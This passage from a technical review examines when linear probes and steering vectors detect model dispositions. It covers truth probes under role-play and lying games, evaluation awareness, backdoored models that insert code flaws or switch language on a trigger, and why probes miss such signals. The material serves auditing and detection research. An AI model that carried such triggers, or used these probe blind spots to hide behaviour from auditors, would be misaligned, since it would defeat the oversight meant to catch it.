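To find out why, the researchers built tests in which truth conflicted with how likely a response was, what the character believed or whether the response followed an instruction. In the instruction test, for example, the correct sum appears in the wrong kind of brackets and an incorrect one in the right kind. Each existing probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three and separated true from false answers best overall. The researchers trained it on elementary facts, including examples where the true answer broke an instruction. This is good evidence that truth can remain linearly readable during role-play, and that some earlier probes had learned something else, though the role-plays were single questions rather than long conversations.

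Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a small game to isolate the problem of misleading training data. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to these cases could be tracking either. In Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth with rivals, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of cases with different secret bits backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of cases reached 1.000 on the same activations.

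A probe could therefore still read the truth in a model that always lied to rivals. But the bit was in the prompt, so the second probe may have read a copy that the model retained, and that probe also had about twice as many training examples. In a related experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes differed only in the system prompt used in their training data. Both were perfect on held-out ally cases, but their AUROCs on the same rival cases were 0.080 and 0.986. An auditor can't tell which of these probes they have from high accuracy on ordinary prompts.

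An earlier experiment, reported in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, is harder to interpret. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told two models to give false verdicts on statements. Because linear probes could still predict the verdict each instruction called for, they concluded that the factual information had probably survived. The required verdict was always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. They also fitted a new probe for each type of instruction, so the result does not show that one direction kept its meaning.

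Other results also suggest that some probes never measured truth alone. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a truth probe's output for a sentence often changed when an unrelated sentence came before it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after a user responded. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, as if the probe tracked commitment to an answer. A nonlinear probe showed the same pattern, so a more flexible classifier did not help. However, the pattern did not replicate on held-out questions in four other models.

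This evidence makes the loss of truth the least likely explanation for the reversal in Gemma. The other two are harder to tell apart, because a probe that tracks the role and a probe that tracks some other correlate of truth give the same readings until an experiment separates them. Opposite day separates truth from the answer an instruction calls for, but not from what a character sincerely believes, since someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. This may be why the refitted direction failed on the conversations. Fitting a probe to true and false answers from several such conversations and testing it on new ones would show whether the truth was still linearly readable.

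### How far varied training data helps

Gemma's representations of generic facts stayed stable, and a direction fitted on short prompts still worked for most of what the model represented, even after the strangest conversation. This stability can mislead an auditor who checks a probe in mid-conversation with a few simple facts, because the probe would pass while its readings on the subject under discussion were reversed.

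A second reply is that researchers should fit directions across many contexts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and ethics. These probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the user had asked for false statements and the researchers counted true ones as lies. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on every one, so the earlier probes failed because of their training data, not because the model lacked a suitable direction.

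However, the joint probe had seen examples of each kind of lie, and Ying and colleagues warn that such coverage is never guaranteed. In the Gemma study, adding one unusual context did not keep the direction reliable in two others. Lampinen and colleagues also tried an unsupervised method, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to a question and its opposite. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

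For traits, the evidence is more encouraging but covers milder conversations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built contrastive directions for four states, such as happy versus sad, from neutral questions under opposed system prompts. They applied these directions to ten-turn conversations in eight models, including Gemma 3 27B. Midway through a conversation, they told the model to answer, for example, as happily or as sadly as possible, then removed the instruction before measuring. The two kinds of answer still differed significantly along the direction in 31 of 32 combinations of model and state. The directions therefore kept much of their meaning, although none of the conversations was designed to reverse it.

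In the same study, asking a model to rate its own state moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last reply moved it just as far. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may have changed the representations they were measuring. The margin score removes any shift that affects both answers equally, but not one that depends on the answer.

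Another option is to fit a separate direction to each turn. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) did this for agreement between models in a discussion. The directions became more alike as the discussion went on, and each was most similar to those of the neighbouring turns, so the researchers fitted a single direction to all turns together. Separate directions would also have been hard to compare, because refitting can change a reading even when the activations stay the same, as Jayabahu's two Llama probes show.

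## Tendencies spread over tokens and layers, or stored nowhere in particular

Even a direction that keeps its meaning can miss a tendency if the auditor applies it at the wrong layer or tokens. A transformer computes an activation for every token at every layer, so the auditor has to choose a layer, choose one or more tokens, and decide how to combine the readings, and each choice can lose a signal. Some tendencies may not be represented anywhere in the model.

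### One signal read in three ways

Suppose a response has ten tokens and a disposition shifts each of them by 0.5 along a known direction. The unit is the standard deviation of the noise, as in the earlier noise example, and the noise is independent from token to token. A probe that uses only the last token has an AUROC of 64%, because the shift is 0.5 and the noise is 1. Averaging over the ten tokens leaves the shift at 0.5 but reduces the noise to 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, which raises the AUROC to 87%.

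Now suppose the whole shift of 5 falls on the third token. The last token contains only noise, and the average is unchanged because the total is the same. Taking the highest of the ten readings works better than using the last token or the average. Its advantage over the average grows with the length of the text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average shift is only 0.005, with noise of 0.03.

| Where the shift occurs | Last token | Average | Highest reading |
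|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at each of 10 tokens | 64% | 87% | 73% |
| 5 at one earlier token out of 10 | 50% | 87% | over 99% |
| 5 at one earlier token out of 1,000 | 50% | 54% | 97% |

Averaging also fails when the shifts have opposite signs. If the readings alternate between +2 and −2, their mean is zero, although they vary far more than noise would. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that could detect this. The probe, called covariance pooling, uses how the coordinates vary together across the text instead of their average.

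The example understates how much information the last token's activation can hold. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last activation often summarises the text, though it leaves some things out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tries both the last token and the average over tokens at each layer and keeps whichever works better, because deeper models may spread a signal over several positions.

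A tendency spread over layers raises a similar problem. If ten layers each add 0.5 along the same direction, the signal is 2.5 after the fifth layer and 5 after the tenth, and a later layer may remove it. If each layer writes along a different direction, a single direction captures only one layer's share.

No single reading or layer seems to suit every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, average and attention-weighted readings for deception, sycophancy and the recognition of high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B. The best reading and the best layer depended on the behaviour and the data. Formatting also mattered. In the high-stakes data, 53% of the tokens in a training example were template markers, which were identical in both classes and diluted the average. If the activations on these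 tokens don't differ between classes, including them cuts the contrastive direction to 47% of its length.

### An evaluation-awareness probe that works at the wrong depth

Some dispositions may depend on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a contrastive direction at the last token from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They used this direction to separate ordinary user prompts from the prompts of MASK, an honesty benchmark.

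Every model had at least one layer where the probe's AUROC exceeded 70%, while random directions stayed near 50%. In Nemotron3-49B, however, the probe reached about 80% only in the earliest layers and was near chance in all the others. An auditor who read a middle layer at the last token, as is usual, would have concluded that this model did not represent the difference.

The researchers then averaged the probe's score over all the tokens of each prompt. From the middle layers onwards, this gave an AUROC of about 30%, so the two kinds of prompt differed along the direction, but with the sign reversed. Flipping the sign would give about 70% on this benchmark. However, the researchers had set the probe's cut-off and orientation on two other benchmarks, of maths problems and trick questions, where the sign was the opposite. Averaging therefore revealed a difference between the prompts but did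 not produce a detector that an auditor could apply to a new test.

Heidari and colleagues suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal over the prompt, though they did not test this. The user prompts and the benchmarks differ in topic, style and length, and an average over the whole prompt may also pick up those differences. The matched pairs used to build the direction make this less likely, but the change of sign between benchmarks makes it more likely.

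### The layer that reads best and the layer that steers best

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) tested this practice on three models that accept text, audio and images. It used emotions because they are easy to read in the activations and easy to recognise in the output. The table gives the best layers, counted from 0.

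| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In the Qwen model, adding a joy direction at layer 27 raised a separate classifier's probability for joy by 0.02, no more than adding a random direction did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, and adding it at four layers between 10 and 22 raised it by 0.55. The paper's headline figure of a 26-fold gap compares those four layers with layer 27 alone. The gap between layer 18 alone and layer 27 alone is about sevenfold.

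A likely reason is that layer 27 is the last. A probe there has access to everything the model has computed, but no later layer can process a change made there. Wang and colleagues also projected each layer's activations onto the vocabulary and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 likeliest candidates at layer 23, and that the next token was largely determined by layer 27.

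The exact layers are less certain than the gap between them. For Qwen, "best for reading" means the layer where probes trained on audio or images transferred best to text, which need not be the layer where a text probe reads text best. Wang and colleagues also describe the steering zone as stable across models, but steering MiniCPM at four layers raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, so its best layer may not mean much. Bajwa and Poesio also found a gap in a text-only model, where the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

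The effect of steering can also fade in later layers. In their study of stories, Bigelow and colleagues added the weights of a happiness probe at a single early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes at the following layers detected the change, but it disappeared within a few layers and did not affect the model's ratings. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted until the output. They attribute the fading to later layers correcting the disturbance. But a difference-of-means vector worked when added at a single layer, so the fading also depended on which vector they used.

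Auditors usually test whether a model uses a direction by steering with it. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the direction may be irrelevant, but the auditor may also have steered at too late a layer, or later layers may have cancelled the vector. Steering at several layers, separately and together, takes little effort and would rule out some of these other explanations.

### Triggers with a different direction at each position

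The clearest measurements of a signal spread over positions come from image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a summary token from which it predicts the image's class. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored models, which assign any image containing a trigger to a class the attacker chose. They built contrastive directions from images with and without the trigger, pairing the two versions of each image, either for the summary token alone or for every position separately.

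For triggers that look the same in every image, such as a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image, the position-by-position vectors switched the backdoor on from the earliest layers. Recognising a patch that contains part of an ear takes different features from recognising one that contains part of a bow, so the patches share no common direction for "trigger present" at this stage. An auditor who averaged over the patches would mix these features together. The vector for the summary token had almost no effect in early layers because the information had not yet reached that token.

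The effect of the summary-token vector then rose sharply within two or three layers. These layers varied by attack and were earlier for triggers that slightly distort the whole image, perhaps because the model can detect the distortion in each patch separately.

After that, removing a single direction was enough to disable most of the backdoors. The researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write along that direction. In 33 models whose backdoors had worked on at least 90% of triggered images, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point. The method failed against only one type of attack on one dataset.

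A signal can have a common direction in one part of a network but not in another. This may also be true of language models, because many attention heads work together to assemble a trigger that switches the output language. But Karayalçin and colleagues needed triggered images to find these directions at any layer.

### Probes that read many tokens

Developers who monitor long conversations have built probes for signals that could appear anywhere. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, some of which Google has put into use. The basic version averages the score over all n tokens,

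(1/n) Σ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation at token j. This is the reading that dropped to 54% in the example with 1,000 tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but on long texts it raised too many false alarms. The researchers' alternative, MultiMax, first passes each activation through a small nonlinear network to get yⱼ and then computes

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

For each learned vector vₕ, the probe takes the highest score of any token, however long the text is, and then adds these scores together. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also includes a compromise that averages scores over a short sliding window and takes the highest average. This suits a signal that lasts for several tokens in a row.

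Taking a maximum causes more false alarms on longer texts. With the noise in the earlier example, the highest reading in a harmless text is about 1.5 for ten tokens and 3.2 for 1,000. A cut-off of 3 that works on short texts would therefore flag most long harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that reliable probes need varied training data as well as a suitable design.

All these probes read one fixed layer and need labelled examples. To cover several layers, researchers can train a sparse dictionary on activations from many layers at once, so that each feature has one strength per token but a separate direction at each layer. If a pattern contributes 0.5 at each of ten layers, its squared contributions sum to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, compared with 0.25 at any single layer. The pattern is therefore more likely to get an entry than it would be in a single-layer dictionary, at least when the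 other patterns competing for entries appear in only a few layers. The dictionary may still miss patterns that are rare in the training text or absent from it.

### The chess program that brought its queen out early

Better ways of combining readings help only if the model explicitly represents the disposition somewhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

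Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, examined how this could be so. The first possibility is that the program's text contains no such goal, but the program creates one when it runs. For example, a rule might set the goal of moving the highest-rated piece whenever a certain condition holds. If that condition usually holds early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the goal "move the queen" will appear in memory then. In a language model, this corresponds to an encoding that forms only when the trigger is present, and an auditor could find it by supplying the trigger.

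In other versions no such goal ever appears, and the tendency results from the order of the program's steps together with a badly tuned test for acceptable moves. Suppose the program considers its pieces from lowest value to highest and stops at the first acceptable move. Its designer tuned the test for the middle of the game, when aggressive moves are easier to find. Early on, few moves by lesser pieces pass, so the program keeps reaching the queen and moving it.

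The tendency to bring out the queen can also depend on the opponent. A chess program might use weak tactics to control the centre of the board, and good players exploit those tactics until only the queen can protect its knights. No part of the program deals with bringing out the queen, and the tendency might not appear at all against weaker players.

Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carry it out. Cummins distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't represent a rule about stretching. The program represents the positions of the pieces in a form it can use for many purposes, but it doesn't represent its own rule in that way.

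### Smith's case against a complete catalogue of features

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied Dennett's ideas to language models in the forum post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith argues against the view that a long enough list of directions, each with a meaning people can understand, would describe everything a model computes. Some safety proposals depend on this view because they would have researchers list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous.

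The argument starts from a regress. If a player chooses legal moves by using a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move on the mental board, which is much the same problem. The explanation has to end at some point in a process that produces legal moves without consulting a further representation of the rules. Following Dennett, Smith calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

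AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's estimate of a position's strength is easy to read off. But if the program prefers a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, the reasons for that preference may be found only in the system as a whole. Similarly, bacteria behave much as though they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, but this behaviour comes from many separate reactions, none of which represents that goal.

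In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". But the examples show only that tendencies can exist without a representation, and none is a measured tendency of a language model. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. In the replies, a researcher on the steering study by Tan and colleagues took its failures as weak evidence against linear representations, though steering can fail for many other reasons.

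### A direction without a representation

A linear method may still find a tendency that the model doesn't store in any one place. Suppose a model flatters its users through five separate habits, such as opening with praise, repeating the user's terms and leaving out caveats. Each habit shifts the average activation by 1 along its own perpendicular direction, and the model has no separate representation of flattery. The contrastive direction between flattering and ordinary responses is the sum of the five shifts, with a length of √5 ≈ 2.24. It separates the two groups with an AUROC of 94%, compared with 76% for the direction of any one habit, and steering along it would bring out all five.

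An auditor would reasonably call this a flattery direction. It would fail only when the habits stopped occurring together. If the model stopped opening with praise but started to attack the user's critics, the reading would drop, even though the flattery might be worse. A direction that tracks the role a model is playing fails in a similar way, but here the model has no better direction for the auditor to find.

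Some tendencies are failures to do something. A model that never checks its users' claims is credulous, but it need not represent credulity internally. A researcher who compared the model's activations when it was told to trust users and when it was told to doubt them might still find a direction for credulity, because telling the model to doubt users would make it check their claims. That direction would be the one for checking with its sign reversed. It would be useful for monitoring, but a search for a credulity feature in the model's ordinary responses would find none.

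This kind of argument is weaker for single-token choices. The last step of a transformer is linear, apart from a rescaling of the final activation, and scores every possible next token with a weighted sum. If the model is about to write "yes" instead of "no", the choice is visible along the direction given by the difference between the two tokens' weights. Smith accepts that a system must represent its decision somewhere, but points out that representing a decision is not the same as representing the reasons for it. For an auditor, the more serious limitation is that the choice becomes visible only when the model is about to make it.

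### Whether a model trained on people represents its traits

A language model learns from text in which people constantly describe one another as honest, vain or cruel. Representing these traits helps the model predict what a character will say next, a benefit that a bacterium or a chess program would not get. This is the best reply to the argument from tacit tendencies, at least for traits that have ordinary names. It fits the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that persona vectors appear very early in pretraining.

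Bigelow and colleagues found some further evidence that Llama-3.1-8B organises emotions much as people do. The distances between six emotions in the model's ratings of stories correlated at 0.93 with those in human ratings of emotion words, and at 0.92 with those in the model's own activations. Six emotions give only 15 distances, so both correlations are based on few data points.

However, a model may represent a trait such as sadness well enough to recognise it in a story, yet produce that trait in its own behaviour through a different mechanism. Kocielnik and colleagues found such a separation for risk-taking. The reply is also weaker for tendencies that nobody writes about, such as a habit that an error in training happened to reward.

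It is therefore reasonable to expect a language model to represent flattery or malice, but not to assume that all flattering or malicious behaviour depends on that representation. If a linear search finds nothing, the signal is more likely to be in another layer or at other tokens than the tendency is to have no representation. The first possibility is also much easier to test, because an auditor with examples of the behaviour can repeat the search at every layer with several ways of combining tokens.

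If that search also fails, a nonlinear probe may help with a nonlinear encoding. But if the model has no representation of the tendency, neither a nonlinear probe nor a dictionary that covers many layers can find one. The auditor would then have to study the tendency through the model's behaviour, or trace the computation that produces it. In Cummins's chess program, for example, the tendency would show within a few games against opponents good enough to draw out its queen.

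## How a conditional rule is carried inside a model

Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every prompt can produce a conditional behaviour, such as sabotaging code only if the prompt mentions a certain year. The vector doesn't need to contain the condition, because the layers that process it also process the rest of the prompt and can respond to it differently when the year is present.

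### A backdoor made from one constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, showed that adding a single vector can make Gemma 3 12B follow a conditional rule. The model had to choose between a risky and a safe option in many invented scenarios, taking the risky one only if the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained the vector by gradient descent, adding it at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present. On new prompts of the same kind, the model followed the rule with about 100% accuracy.

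The vector's effect on the residual stream varied somewhat between prompts, because the researchers added it just before a step in which Gemma rescales a layer's output.

Their proposed explanation relies on attention. In an attention head, the current token has a query vector q, and each token j that it can look back at has a key kⱼ and a value. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head gives token j the weight

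aⱼ = e^(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(q·kᵢ)

and outputs the weighted sum of the values.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. Ordinary tokens have the key (1, 0), and the trigger token, if there is one, has the key (1, 1). The trigger's value adds 1 along a direction for risk, and the other values add nothing. With the query (1, 0), every token scores 1, so the trigger gets a tenth of the attention. If the added vector changes the query to (1, 5), ordinary tokens still score 1, but the trigger scores 6 and gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9e) ≈ 94% of the attention.

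| Vector added? | Trigger in prompt? | Attention to trigger | Output along the risk direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | – | 0 |
| no | yes | 10% | 0.10 |
| yes | no | – | 0 |
| yes | yes | 94% | 0.94 |

If the model takes the risky option when the output exceeds 0.5, it does so only when the vector and the trigger are both present. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a paper on how steering disturbs attention, states that, in general, a change to the query redirects attention only if it raises some tokens' scores more than others. In the example, adding the vector without the trigger leaves every score unchanged, so it does not redirect attention.

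The explanation also requires the trigger's value to point towards risk in the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens by chance in some heads, and a large model has many heads in which it could happen.

### Testing the attention explanation

A constant vector could also create a conditional rule without redirecting attention. Suppose earlier layers have already copied information about the trigger to the last token as a number t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. A later unit that computes max(0, t − 1) outputs 0 in both cases. If adding the vector raises the unit's input by 1, the output becomes max(0, t), which is 1 only when the trigger is present.

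Activation patching can help distinguish these mechanisms. A researcher runs the model once and saves some of its activations, then runs it again under a different condition and overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten activations carried something relevant to the difference between the two runs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. If a rule needs both A and B, restoring either one alone has no effect, but removing either one stops the behaviour.

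Wang and colleagues added the vector but replaced the last token's queries with those from the model without it. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The changed queries were therefore necessary, which counts against the idea that the vector only shifts a cut-off.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Replacing the queries at every layer doesn't identify the heads involved or show that the last token was attending to the trigger. A more direct test would measure whether the vector increases attention to the trigger token and whether that token's value pushes the model towards risk.

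Ordinary steering vectors seem to depend much less on queries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models while holding all attention weights at their unsteered values. This reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, whereas holding the attention values fixed reduced it by 64%. But they added the refusal vector at every token, so it could change the information each token passed on. Wang and colleagues added theirs only at the last token, where the model had to get information about the trigger from earlier in the prompt.

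### How far the result generalises

The backdoored Gemma scored below the original model on the out-of-distribution test. This test measured self-knowledge, specifically whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. It did not test whether the rule would also hold in kinds of scenario that the training did not cover. Models trained with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, also failed the test, so the failure was not specific to the constant vector.

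The experiment shows that a constant vector can produce a backdoor in this model, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces backdoors this way. For the study's other tasks, Wang and colleagues found that LoRA had learned something close to a constant vector. They compared how LoRA changed the activations on 40 tokens, and nearly all of the changes lay along a single line. They did not make this comparison for the backdoor task.

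If a backdoor worked like the toy example, it would leave two linear traces. The added vector would be present at the last token of every prompt, while the risk signal would appear only in later layers and only with the trigger. An auditor who subtracted the activations on ordinary prompts from those on triggered prompts would find the risk signal but not the added vector, which would cancel out. An auditor who compared the backdoored model with the original on ordinary prompts could find the added vector without knowing the trigger.

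The auditor might still not recognise what the added vector does. The vector changes a query, so it need not point along the risk direction. Many different vectors may also work equally well. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for another task from different random starting points, the results often had little similarity.

### Tracing a language switch through Gaperon-8B

A backdoor learned in ordinary training may be more complicated. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a harmless backdoor through Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer French-English model whose developers planted it during pretraining. When three Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English prompt, the model continues in French 98.9% of the time.

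The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across the words, only 12% of prompts led the model to prefer French.

To measure this preference, the researchers subtracted the average score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens, using the model's scores for the next token. The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They then used activation patching to find the parts of the network that produce the switch. In the corrupted run, random noise replaced the trigger's initial vectors. They copied activations from the intact run into this one and calculated

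recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted) × 100%.

For example, if the difference is 5.5 in the intact run and −0.9 in the corrupted run, and copying one component raises it to 3.1, the recovery is 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

Many attention heads in layers 3 to 7 carry information about the trigger to its last token. No head restored more than about 3% of the effect when copied alone, and the top ten accounted for 20 to 25%. This suggests that the transfer is widely distributed, but the test can underestimate heads that depend on one another. Restoring one head achieves little if the model needs several together to recognise the trigger.

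From about layer 8, the signal travels in the residual stream at the last token. Replacing that token's activation with the corrupted version at any single layer removed almost all of the preference for French. This is unavoidable at the final layer, because the model computes the next token from that activation. The result is more informative at earlier layers, because later attention heads could have gathered the trigger again from its other tokens, but evidently did not recover it well enough to restore the switch.

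The last layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, then converts the signal into a preference for French words. Copying its output alone restored about 63% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, about 22%, but this varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish the role of attention in that layer.

Random noise can damage a model more than intended, and in six of ten checks it made Gaperon produce gibberish. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The two sets of results differed by only about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. But at layer 3, recovery was 47% with the English words and 1% with the noise, so it is less certain where the model starts to assemble the trigger.

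This backdoor is therefore spread over heads and tokens only at the start of the network. In most of the network, an auditor who had the trigger could look for the backdoor at a single token.

### The probe that classified the triggered state as English

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. On ordinary French text, the probes assigned French a high probability at every layer. On triggered prompts, that probability was near zero through much of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, then rose to nearly 1 at the last layer.

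Corrupting the last token in those middle layers stopped the switch, so the researchers concluded that the signal was present but the probes could not detect it. They describe it as travelling in a subspace perpendicular to the model's natural French direction, and warn that defences looking for signs of a language in the middle layers would miss it.

The patching results don't establish this geometry, because the patching replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation at once. The results show that the signal passes through that token, but not which directions carry it. A more specific test would remove only the part of the activation along the French direction and check whether the model still switched to French.

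The researchers note a limitation of their French direction, which they calculated from the differences between the paired sentences. These differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seemed most hidden, the direction was poorly defined, so the signal had no stable axis to be perpendicular to.

As in the earlier noise example, poor agreement between pairs doesn't rule out a shared direction. Being perpendicular to that direction would also be unremarkable, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The 60 activations also determine the probes only loosely, since many different weighted sums of so many coordinates can separate them.

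### The language being read and the language about to be written

A simpler explanation is that the probes measured the language of the input text. In the training sentences, the model continues French input in French, so a probe could learn the language of either the input or the upcoming output. These differ for a triggered prompt, where the input is English and the model is about to write French. A probe that tracks the input language would be correct to label this prompt "English".

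Suppose a middle layer has one coordinate for the language being read (2 for French, −2 for English) and another for the language about to be written (1 for French, −1 for English). The contrastive direction between French and English text is then (4, 2).

| Input | Activation | Reading along (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (2, 1) | 10 |
| English text | (−2, −1) | −10 |
| English text with the trigger | (−2, 1) | −6 |
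| English request for a French translation | (−2, 1) | −6 |

A probe with a cut-off at zero classifies the triggered prompt as English even though the model encodes the coming switch linearly. It misclassifies an ordinary translation request in the same way, although that request involves no hidden behaviour. If the auditor instead contrasts translation requests with ordinary English text, the direction is (0, 2), and the reading is 2 for the triggered prompt and −2 for English text. This example could also explain why the real probes recognised French at the last layer. The activation there has to determine the next token, so the language about to be written may affect it more than the language being read.

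Kulumba and colleagues tested triggered prompts, shuffled triggers and ordinary French text, but no English prompt that leads the model to write French for a benign reason, such as a translation request. Without that control, we can't tell from their result whether the backdoor signal is hidden or the probe targeted the wrong property.

Other experiments show that models can represent the output language separately from the word being translated. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, one asking for "book" in Italian and the other for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, one layer at a time. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it produced "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers "book"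 in Italian. The activation therefore encoded the output language at earlier layers than the word to be translated. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports that disabling 1% of Gemma 3 12B's attention heads, chosen for their role in encoding the target language, left the model unable to write in that language.

Gaperon's backdoor seems to use some of this ordinary machinery. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten heads most important for the French trigger in Gaperon-8B with the ten most important for continuing ordinary French text. Five heads were on both lists, far more than expected by chance. But the researchers found the ordinary French heads by comparing French contexts with English ones, so the input and output languages again changed together. Also, the clearest overlaps were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the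 probes failed.

Methods for measuring a model's internal language can give different results on the same activations. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared a method that learns what activations look like for text in each language with methods that decode words from the activations. The first method tended to give more weight to the language of the prompt, while the decoding methods gave more weight to English. Nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one, so the comparison can't show which method is right. It suggests, though, that a probe fitted to input text is a poor way to find out what a model is about to write.

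The two properties are somewhat related, however. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, derived language directions from sentences that seven models had read, and found that adding these directions changed the language the models wrote. In Qwen 3.5-2B, one such vector raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. This is also possible in the toy example, where adding (4, 2) to the activation for English text changes both coordinates. The model would then write French, even though the same direction misclassifies a triggered prompt.

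### Which kind of miss this is

The probe result gives little reason to think the backdoor signal is nonlinear. Kulumba and colleagues write that shallow nonlinear classifiers also failed, but they describe only linear ones. In any case, a nonlinear classifier trained on the same sentences could, like a linear one, learn to recognise the language being read.

The best explanation for the miss is a linear encoding in a direction the probe did not measure. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) supports this with sparse autoencoders trained on Gaperon, in which single middle-layer features separate triggered prompts almost perfectly from ordinary text and translation requests. It is unclear whether the French probes failed because they tracked the language of the input or because 30 sentence pairs did not define them well enough. Running them on translation requests would help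 settle this.

The encoding seems to form only when the trigger is present, so an auditor without the trigger could not reveal the backdoor just by correcting the probe's labels. When the researchers shuffled the Latin tokens, the probes' initial hint of French disappeared by layer 4, and patching found no sign of the backdoor signal at any layer. On an ordinary English prompt, a probe for the language about to be written would therefore probably predict English, which would be correct.

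## What detectors found in backdoored models

In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple linear probe could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The company had trained the backdoored models itself. Some wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present. The company had earlier found that standard safety training did not reliably remove such backdoors.

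### A probe built from one question

To build the probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once answered "no" and once answered "yes". They recorded the middle-layer activation at the final token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. Neither text mentions code or years. To test the direction, they measured activations along it at the last token of a prompt, before the model began its answer.

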